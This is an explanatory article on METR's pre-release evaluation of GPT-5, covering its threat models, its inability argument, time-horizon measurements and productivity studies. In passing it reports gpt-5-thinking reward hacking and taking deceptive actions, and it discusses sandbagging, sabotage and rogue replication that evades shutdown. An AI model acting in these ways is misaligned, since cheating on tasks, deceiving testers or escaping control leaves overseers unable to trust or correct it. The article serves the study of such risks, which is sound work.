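# METR's GPT-5 evaluation: how it argued that the model was unlikely to cause catastrophe by acting autonomously

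## What METR set out to judge, and the argument it gave

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems for signs that they could cause a catastrophe. In the summer of 2025 it spent three weeks examining GPT-5 before OpenAI released the model on August 7. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting on its own, whether by automating AI research, running itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. METR argued that GPT-5 lacked the ability to do these things, and fell short by enough that a somewhat better model probably could not do them either.

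METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and later became a separate organisation, according to the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* page. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, where her tasks included checking code models for misalignment before release, according to METR's page on her. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no payment for evaluations. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens (the units of text in which model usage is measured). METR marks the GPT-5 report on its public list of evaluations as a partnership with the developer. The list also includes eleven earlier reports, going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR wrote three of these, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models, with no company involved.

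GPT-5 is a system of several models. A router sends each question either to a fast model, gpt-5-main, or to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI presents as the successor to its o3. METR tested gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before answering. METR could read those traces in some of its tests. This account relies on OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document that summarises METR's findings, and on METR's later publications, mainly its November 2025 evaluation of a successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

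### The four conclusions

As OpenAI reports them, METR "tentatively" reached these conclusions:

1. gpt-5-thinking is unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold.
2. It is unlikely to be able to mislead researchers about its abilities in a significant, strategic way, or to sabotage further AI development.
3. It is unlikely to be capable of rogue replication.
4. All of this holds with some margin, and would probably go on holding through some further incremental development, meaning a gain no greater than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

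The first three conclusions are based on threat models. A threat model describes a way an AI system could cause severe harm, which turns a claim too vague to check into one that can be tested. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers do this by breaking up the claim that their AI "won't cause a catastrophe" into particular outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the company's server, and then arguing about each.

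METR defined two of its threat models most clearly in November 2025. AI R&D automation means AI systems making AI researchers more than ten times faster than researchers with no AI help, or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. METR worries that a tenfold speed-up, though not a disaster in itself, could cause or worsen many other risks if someone stole the system or its developer handled it carelessly. Rogue replication means an AI system acquiring the resources it needs to run independently of humans, keeping them, and evading attempts to shut it down.

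METR calls both of these "precursors" to an AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower governments and perhaps kill very many people. METR reasons that if a model lacks the abilities for either precursor, the risk of takeover is probably low overall. This argument is useful because an evaluator can test for an early step much more easily than for the catastrophe itself. But it works only to the extent that a catastrophe has to pass through one of these steps, and METR concedes that there may be other paths.

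An AI agent that quietly sabotaged work at an AI company could weaken people's ability to prevent a later takeover, even if it never replicated itself or sped up research tenfold. METR assessed GPT-5 for this, but three months later it left general "lab sabotage" out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation. It explained that it had found it hard to define which kinds of sabotage should count, and that a convincing assessment might take much deeper work with the developer. That is a reason to be less confident in the sabotage half of the second conclusion than in the rest. In OpenAI's summary, "more than tenfold" is also the only numerical threshold, and how much misleading would be "significant" is left to judgement.

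METR included the fourth conclusion because it received access to GPT-5 shortly before release. The dangers it was assessing can arise before then, from internal use of a model or theft of its weights. According to OpenAI, METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time for countermeasures would already have passed. METR therefore wanted a conclusion that also covered the near future.

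### The premises

The system card gives METR's grounds very briefly. Laid out as an argument they come to this:

- The harms in question take abilities well beyond those of current AI systems.
- gpt-5-thinking is an on-trend improvement over earlier models, and it lacks those abilities by a reasonable margin.
- Other evidence, from the model's reasoning traces and from OpenAI's answers to METR's questions, raised no serious doubt about that finding.
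- So gpt-5-thinking, or a model that improves on it only incrementally, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by these routes.

Each part of METR's work supports a particular step in this argument. To defend the claim that causing these harms would take far greater abilities than GPT-5 has, METR needed to estimate how capable an AI agent would have to be to do most of a research team's work, or to keep control of its own servers when people try to take them away. Nobody can test this safely, so the estimate has to rest on reasoning about what these tasks would involve and on experience with existing agents.

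METR measured the model's shortfall using its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes 50% of the time. For gpt-5-thinking, this was around two and a quarter hours. The premise that the model fell short also depends on METR's checks for whether something other than lack of ability, such as faulty tasks, had lowered the score.

METR drew on two sources for the claim that nothing else cast doubt on the result. It ran an automated monitor over reasoning traces and read some by hand, looking for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. It also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model and its training, and the answers are the developer assurances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the review of reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on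 purpose, and that the answers raised its confidence that the measurements and the monitoring were not misleading. Finally, extending the conclusion from gpt-5-thinking to its successors requires an assumption about how quickly ability will grow.

The margin in the second premise protects the conclusion against ordinary measurement errors. If METR set the dangerous level somewhat too high, or somewhat underestimated the model's ability, the conclusion still holds as long as the two errors together are smaller than the gap between the two levels. But if a model deliberately failed its tests, its score would put no upper limit on its real ability, and a margin computed from that score would mean little. METR therefore needed the traces and the assurances to justify treating the score as a measurement of the model's ability.

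Being "on-trend" matters because, if gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 by about as much as past experience would predict, what people learned from earlier models carries over to it, and a large hidden ability becomes less plausible. OpenAI told METR that the measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in effective training compute. METR granted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests, which included no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging. It thought that robustly faking the results without detection was probably well beyond current models, and would have required an unlikely, abrupt change in what the model could do, what it had access to, or how faithfully its traces reflected its reasoning. It is somewhat circular to use a model's modest abilities to show that it could not have faked modest abilities. METR addressed this with evidence that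 does not depend on the model's cooperation, which was the record of earlier models and the developer's knowledge of how it trained this one. The strength of the whole argument depends a good deal on how independent that evidence is.

### An inability argument

This is called an inability argument. It holds that a system is safe because, in any realistic setting, it lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues identified it as one of four kinds of argument that might go into a safety case for advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. They illustrated the four kinds with a robber and a diamond. The robber may fail to steal the diamond because he is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), or because he is honest and does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head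 of a security service, whose word we trust, may assure us that the diamond is safe (deference).

In the standard form of the argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies an unrestricted system could use to cause the harm. The red team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that any system capable of those strategies should be able to do. The system fails these tasks even after developers fine-tune it on human demonstrations of them. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the system had it, that the system will not acquire the ability during deployment, and that the red team was about as good at finding strategies as the system or its users would be.

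METR's argument is a looser version of this. It relied mainly on a general measure, the length of software task that gpt-5-thinking could handle, rather than on proxies for particular takeover strategies. METR expected that much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning to draw out hidden ability, would become necessary as models neared dangerous levels. The argument made up for the missing rigour with the distance between gpt-5-thinking's abilities and those levels. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety and think inability arguments need a large one, because users may find better ways to deploy a model than its testers did. Their example is GPT-2, a model from the previous decade that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone builds around it. METR claimed only "some margin" for gpt-5-thinking.

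This kind of argument rests only on what the model is able to do. The evaluator assumes the worst about the model's motives and the safeguards around it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one such argument, in which the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that the claim should hold even if nothing else stood in the model's way. Evidence of bad conduct therefore does not refute the conclusion. METR found gpt-5-thinking reward hacking, which is getting a task marked as solved by cheating the scoring, and Apollo Research, another outside tester, found it taking deceptive actions in about 4% of runs in tests built to provoke them. A model can do both and still be unable to run a company's servers for itself. Evidence of good conduct would not have strengthened the claim about ability either.

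This kind of argument is appealing because nobody knows how to prove that a model's aims are good. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers assessed the same type of argument from Google DeepMind, which claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They credit DeepMind with a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly.

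DeepMind had argued that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human to do severe harm, and that Gemini lacked it. The reviewers also challenged the first claim by pointing to accidents that had caused severe harm without any such skill. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases the damage came from access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls. So DeepMind's conclusion could be false even if the model lacked that stealth.

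METR's first premise has the same form, but the objection is stronger against some of its threat models than others. It is weak against the research conclusion, because a model that cannot perform at the level of a tenfold speed-up cannot produce one. It is also weak against rogue replication, which by definition requires the system to get, keep and defend its resources. The CrowdStrike case is most relevant to sabotage. One bad change that a reviewer approves without careful checking might be enough, and a model does not need a long time horizon to write one.

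An inability argument also stops working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capability as strong evidence that developers can already gather, but rate them poorly on scalability, because an AI able to do half of the economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. METR has since widened its approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts evidence about AI agents inside four companies into means, motive and opportunity, and an inability argument addresses only the means. By then METR thought that these agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make one highly robust.

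### What the evaluation left out

METR's conclusions cover only what the system card calls "risks from autonomy". They do not cover misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm, or help with biological and chemical weapons, or persuasion. METR listed the same exclusions when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and added alignment and broad effects on society. An inability argument could in principle cover misuse, and Clymer and colleagues include terrorists with chatbots among their examples, but METR made no such argument about misuse of GPT-5.

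Other groups examined several of these questions for OpenAI. SecureBio tested biological knowledge and found that a version of gpt-5-thinking without its usual refusals was broadly similar to the equivalent version of o3. Pattern Labs tested hacking. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs judged that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Microsoft's red team probed eighteen areas of harm, including persuasion, and rated the model qualitatively safer than o3 on the group of risks that persuasion belonged to.

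OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and called the step precautionary, but it described the model as "on the cusp". The rating does not conflict with METR's "unlikely" judgment in the same document, because METR was assessing what the model could do by itself, while OpenAI was assessing what a person could do with its help.

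## Setting the level of ability that would be dangerous

To claim that gpt-5-thinking fell below a dangerous level of ability, METR had to define that level. It based the level on what each threat would involve, and expressed it as a time horizon to compare it with a test score.

### What each threat would take

The research threat has the clearest requirement, a speed-up of more than tenfold. METR thinks this would probably require automating nearly all engineering work, with very little human oversight.

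Rogue replication requires a wider range of skills. A system running on its own would have to get money, rent or steal computers, install a copy of itself and keep that copy working, then start again elsewhere when somebody closed its accounts. METR stresses that the system would also be hiding from fraud-prevention teams and law enforcement, which it expects would take high reliability at operations much more complex than the ones in its tests. Even before anyone started looking for it, the system would need something like a language model service that survives hardware failures. Setting one up is among METR's examples of tasks that take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

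Reliability matters because errors compound. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete a ten-step operation about 11% of the time, if every step must succeed. At 99% per step, it will complete the operation about 90% of the time. This calculation is crude, since a good agent notices and repairs some failures. A system with many copies of itself could also survive losing most of them. The reliability required therefore depends partly on how many attempts the defenders would allow. METR gives no separate number for replication.

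The requirement for sabotage is even vaguer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a report in which Anthropic argued that two of its Claude models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". By that definition, a saboteur has to do lasting damage and avoid notice long enough for the damage to matter. In November 2025 METR argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage. It thought the model probably could not do tasks longer than two hours with 80% success, and it cited evidence that current agents are bad at hiding complicated reasoning from monitors. This argument applies better to a long campaign of deception than to a single planted bug.

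### Why a tenfold speed-up needs nearly complete automation

Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to write a piece of code. If an AI writes it instantly and the engineer spends one hour reading, correcting and understanding it, the work goes ten times faster. No AI can raise that limit by writing faster, because the engineer still needs the hour for checking. In general, if checking takes a share $c$ of the time that writing would have taken, the speed-up cannot exceed $1/c$.

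METR thinks that checking code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If so, a company can get more than a tenfold speedup only if its engineers stop checking much of the code in detail, which is safe only if the AI rarely makes serious mistakes.

METR has roughly measured how long such repairs take. In its *Research Update* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. When the agent's code passed the project's tests, METR estimated that a person would still need 26 minutes on average to bring it up to the project's standard. The tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average, so the repairs would take about a third as long as the original work. At that rate, a team that repaired all the code could work at most three times as fast, and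 it could reach ten times only by repairing at most three pieces of code in ten and accepting the rest unread. The estimate comes from just four passing runs of an old model, and the people making it had not written the original code. Even so, repair time would have to fall from about a third of the original work to a tenth before a team could repair everything and still work ten times as fast.

The work that AI does not do also limits the speed-up. If AI automates a share $s$ of a team's work and the rest takes as long as before, the team becomes at most $1/(1-s)$ times as fast, even if the automated work takes no time. Under this limit, known as Amdahl's law, automating half the work makes the team at most twice as fast, automating 80% makes it at most five times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating at least 90%.

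The ceilings also combine. A team that has automated 95% of its work still spends 5% of the old time on the rest. To work ten times as fast, it can spend only another 5% checking everything the AI produced, about a twentieth of the time that work would have taken by hand.

The share has to be the share of time that the work took before AI, which is easy to get wrong. METR's *Exploratory Transcript Analysis for Estimating Time Savings from Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. The researcher now does 20 hours of pre-AI work in eight hours, a total speedup of 2.5 times. But if the researcher had split the day equally between coding and meetings before AI, the same agent would cut eight hours of work to five, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

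Amdahl's law assumes that a team needs coding and everything else in fixed proportions. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried looser assumptions from economics. When coding becomes cheap, researchers can do more of it and lean on it in place of other work. Kwa's formula for the resulting gain $U$ is

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, $g$ is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, and $\sigma$ measures how easily coding can stand in for other work. When $\sigma$ is 0 it cannot stand in at all, and the gain is capped at $1/(1-\beta)$, as before. When $\sigma$ is 1 the formula becomes $U = g^{\beta}$. Kwa sets $\beta$ at one half. With that value, and no help from AI outside coding, a tenfold gain would need the following:

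| Ease of substitution ($\sigma$) | Largest possible gain | Coding speed-up needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | impossible |
| 0.5 | 4x | impossible |
| 1 | no limit | 100x |
| 2 | no limit | 19x |

Kwa argues that $\sigma$ cannot be 0 at Anthropic, because its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. With fixed proportions, their code output could at most have doubled. He thinks $\sigma$ is at least 0.5. So the 90% rule is not strict, and a company might in principle reach tenfold with half its old work untouched.

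This weakens METR's conclusion about oversight less than it weakens the 90% rule. Engineers who code 19 times faster have about 5% of the old writing time for prompting and checking combined, and those who code 100 times faster have 1%. So even if coding can easily replace other work, engineers would have had to stop reading most of the code to reach these speeds.

A critic could still object to the number ten, because METR's definition is about the speed of researchers, and AI progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that the pace of progress is roughly the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55 times the growth in compute to the power 0.45. By this rule, if compute stayed the same, researchers who were ten times faster would make progress about 3.5 times faster.

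Anthropic watches for a smaller change, a doubling of its overall pace of progress. By Greenblatt's rule, that would happen once researchers were about 3.5 times faster, far below METR's tenfold threshold. Kwa would find even a 1.77-fold pace alarming, because compute is also tripling every year. METR's definition partly covers this worry, since it also counts an AI that sets off a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way. But the tenfold figure is the part evaluators can calculate with. It is a choice about how much acceleration is tolerable, and the arithmetic can only be used to work out what follows from that choice.

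### The 40-hour and 8-hour levels

According to a commentator who summarised METR's GPT-5 report on its release, METR would begin to worry if a model could complete tasks of about 40 hours with 50% success, or 8 hours with 80% success. Certain other discoveries would also lead METR to reassess. By the same account, METR reasoned that the dangerous activities often take weeks of work.

The two thresholds, 40 hours at 50% success and 8 hours at 80%, look like a working week and a working day. METR measured gpt-5-thinking at 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success and 26 minutes with 80%, a ratio of about five. The thresholds have the same ratio, so a model that reached one would normally reach the other at about the same time. Having both helps with an unusual model, such as one that rarely fails at day-long tasks but cannot do longer ones.

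The best guide to METR's reasoning is its explanation, three months later, of why it still considered a level of 20 hours too low for catastrophe through research automation or rogue replication. A model at that level would fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a video game just from playing it, or writing an efficient solver for a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. Unless models became much more robust, it would also fail more than 20% of the time at day-long research tasks, such as restoring the performance of a small language model after someone has scrambled its internal word representations. Someone would then have to put effort into finding out which attempts had failed.

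A model with a 40-hour horizon would still fail at half of its week-long tasks and could not run a research team without supervision. Forty hours is therefore a sensible threshold for concern, and a cautious one if the danger requires near-complete automation.

The threshold might not be cautious enough. METR's time horizon describes one agent working alone on one task, but a company can run many agents on work that its engineers have split into short pieces. In its study of transcripts from January 2026, METR found that the staff member who saved the most time ran more than two main agents at once on average, while colleagues mostly ran one. A team that divided its work well might gain a lot from a model well below the threshold.

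The larger problem is that the levels depend on extrapolation. METR connects test scores to risk through experience with deployed systems, and in August 2025 nobody had experience with a model that could do a week's work. People could see that a model that could do an hour's work had not transformed research, but they could only guess how fast the real-world effect would grow between one hour and forty.

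### Whether benchmarks overstate real usefulness

METR had reason to think the guess erred on the safe side, because it has found that agents rarely do as well in real settings as they do on benchmarks. It therefore treats a benchmark score as a rough upper bound on what a model can do in the world. Its examples are agents that solve hour-long coding problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. If this is right, a model that scores 40 hours in a test is less dangerous than one would expect from its score.

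The main support for this is a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In the first half of 2025, they studied 16 programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use any AI tool or none. Most of those who used AI chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

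The tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

The researchers looked for causes in screen recordings and interviews. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and it lacked much of the unwritten knowledge they relied on. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Like these programmers, engineers at an AI company work on large systems they know well, but much research code is new and short-lived, and AI may help more there.

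The slowdown was surprising because METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour. But the trial compares a person with AI to the same person without it, while a time horizon describes an AI working alone. A model could do half of all hour-long tasks and still slow down someone who uses it badly. So the slowdown alone does not prove that the benchmark exaggerated the model's ability.

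METR tested this more directly by having people read the code. In the study of 18 tasks, the agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, about what one would expect from its time horizon. None of the 15 pieces of code the researchers read was ready to use, and each had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing tests or poor documentation. The researchers suggested that this gap between passing tests and being ready to use helped explain the slowdown.

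A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), included GPT-5 itself. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code without knowing who or what had written them. The changes were solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score fixes to real software. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

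METR does not claim that this shows a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after a review, and METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The faults are therefore weak support for an inability argument, because a better prompt could remove the safety margin they provide.

How much the faults matter also depends on the threat. Untidy code slows down an AI company, because someone has to clean it up before others can build on it. Untidy code and poor documentation matter less to a system trying to copy itself onto a stolen server, because no maintainer has to approve its work. For rogue replication, better evidence of a model's limits is code that does not work and agents that go wrong in practical situations like the vending machine.

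### What later trials found

The slowdown has probably disappeared. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part in the original trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no effect, because the confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers.

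METR does not trust these numbers and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

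An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. Like the trial, the analysis can't account for tasks that people never submitted.

Other methods give higher but less reliable estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them 3 times as fast. These answers may be too high, because participants in the original trial overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

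The survey is most useful for assessing tenfold gains. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more on at least two questions about value, and METR looked at each case. It was confident that two had overstated the value of their work and somewhat suspicious of two more. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

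METR's transcript study produced the highest figures, with seven staff members completing the tasks they gave to a coding agent an estimated 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because the AI judge tended to overestimate how long each task would have taken by hand, and because people also use agents for jobs they would never have done themselves.

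Kwa estimates from the eightfold growth in Anthropic's code that researchers there are probably more than twice as productive, with a central guess of 2.5 times. Other METR staff disagree. Nate Rush, a co-author of the original trial, pointed out that the argument no longer holds if AI writes code 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of the code has very little value.

Checking may also be taking more time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted through May 2026, but review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than the gains. The review wrongly says that METR's second trial left the estimate for the original programmers unchanged, so its summary of the Faros data should be read with some caution too. If the data are right, the gain from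 writing code faster is running into the $1/c$ limit.

The weaker version of METR's original claim still stands. AI is now probably speeding up programmers who were slower with it in early 2025, so METR can no longer cite the slowdown as a description of current tools. But no measurement here comes close to a tenfold gain in the output of a whole research team, even though models have become much better at benchmarks. The conclusion about GPT-5 required the real gain to be far below tenfold, even if AI was useful to programmers, and everything METR has measured since then is consistent with a gain that small.

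This evidence is weaker support for the 40-hour level, because justifying that level requires knowing how the gain will grow as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the trial's method promising as an early warning of AI research automation. But the second trial exposed a flaw, which is that fewer programmers will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful. METR expects this to distort the results more as models improve. It is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which each programmer uses AI for everything or for nothing.

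## Measuring how long a task GPT-5 could complete

To compare GPT-5 with the 40-hour level, METR had to measure the model's ability in hours too. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had worked out how to do this a few months earlier in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and calculated each model's time horizon from the results. The human times rank the tasks by difficulty, so a single scale can cover both a three-second question and a day-long project.

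As Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a model's time horizon is the amount of human labour that it can replace half of the time. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours before it breaks down. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

The suite that METR used in August 2025 had 170 tasks from three collections, and a program scores every task:

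- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One of them asks which of four files is a shell script.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take between one minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplies seven difficult tasks in machine learning engineering, all rated at eight hours.

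HCAST matters most for a model like GPT-5 because it covers nearly all task lengths between a minute and a working day. In one nine-minute task, the model has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics chip.

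METR recruited professionals in these fields to do the same tasks while being timed. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that 140 people made 563 attempts at the 189 tasks in the full HCAST collection. Participants read the same instructions as the model and worked in a matching computer environment. They knew the field but had no prior knowledge of the particular task.

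A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. In the original paper, 148 tasks had human times and 21 had only estimates.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

The model attempts each task about eight times, using a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and work through a long task. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

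METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success $p$ to the length of the task $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

The fit chooses the two numbers $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when written in terms of the odds of success:

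$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so they are not independent measurements. Kwa notes that getting better at very hard tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the curve.

METR takes two further steps to deal with the small number of tasks. HCAST tasks come in families of similar tasks, such as several versions of one Wikipedia research problem, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To get an interval, METR randomly draws task families from its collection, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the answer might change with a different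 set of similar tasks, but it does not allow for errors in the human times.

### GPT-5's result

The 50% horizon for gpt-5-thinking was 2 hours 17 minutes, and OpenAI reports a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. o3's 50% horizon was about an hour and a half.

GPT-5 was nearing the limits of the suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR still found at least seven tasks that gpt-5-thinking never solved and that METR was confident were beyond the model's ability. A commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* says GPT-5 might have reached a higher figure, 161 minutes, without failures caused by faults in the tests.

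The intervals for o3 and GPT-5 overlap a good deal. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the same overlap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models of obviously different ability that the measure barely separates. But much of the uncertainty is shared between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all their scores together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in comparisons and trends than in the horizon of any one model. METR's argument about GPT-5 relies on a single model's horizon, the least certain kind of result the method gives.

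OpenAI called the result "consistent with the long-term trend", while METR's announcement called it consistent with a faster recent one. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, but o3 was already above that line. In 2025 the doubling time was nearer 135 days, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5 about 16 weeks after o3. From o3's horizon of 90 minutes, the slower rate predicts about 131 minutes for GPT-5 and the faster rate about 161. Both predictions are well inside GPT-5's interval, so this one result fits both trends and cannot distinguish between them. METR's argument needed only that GPT-5 was not a sudden jump, which is true on either trend.

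### What the curve implies for longer tasks

The curve has only two parameters, so the two published horizons are enough to reconstruct it. The following calculation is an illustration, not METR's own fit.

GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes and its 50% horizon was 137 minutes. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between those task lengths, a drop of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in log-odds. The lengths are $\log_2(137/26) \approx 2.40$ doublings apart, so the log-odds fall by $1.39/2.40 \approx 0.58$ per doubling. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 0.56.

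| Task length | Doublings from 2 h 17 min | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −3.2 | 86% |
| 1 hour | −1.2 | 67% |
| 2 h 17 min | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.8 | 39% |
| 8 hours | 1.8 | 26% |
| 40 hours | 4.1 | 8% |

On this curve, GPT-5 would complete 8% of 40-hour tasks and 26% of 8-hour tasks. METR's thresholds for concern were 50% at 40 hours and 80% at 8 hours.

The 40-hour figure is much less reliable than the others. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the figure can't be checked against the data. It also depends heavily on the curve's slope. If GPT-5's true 80% horizon were 52 minutes instead of 26, and its 50% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be steeper, and the implied success rate would be 14% at 8 hours and under 2% at 40 hours.

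Being able to retry adds less danger than an 8% success rate might suggest, because an AI system's attempts at the same task are far from independent. If they were independent, ten attempts at a 40-hour task would produce at least one success more than half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at how often a model gets the same result every time it attempts a task. If attempts were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets of attempts, but it happened in 83%.

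A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours tends to succeed at some two-hour tasks and fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. This limits how much it helps to retry a failed task. It also means that someone who knows which tasks suit the model could get much more reliable work from it than the 50% figure suggests.

### How METR revised the figure in 2026

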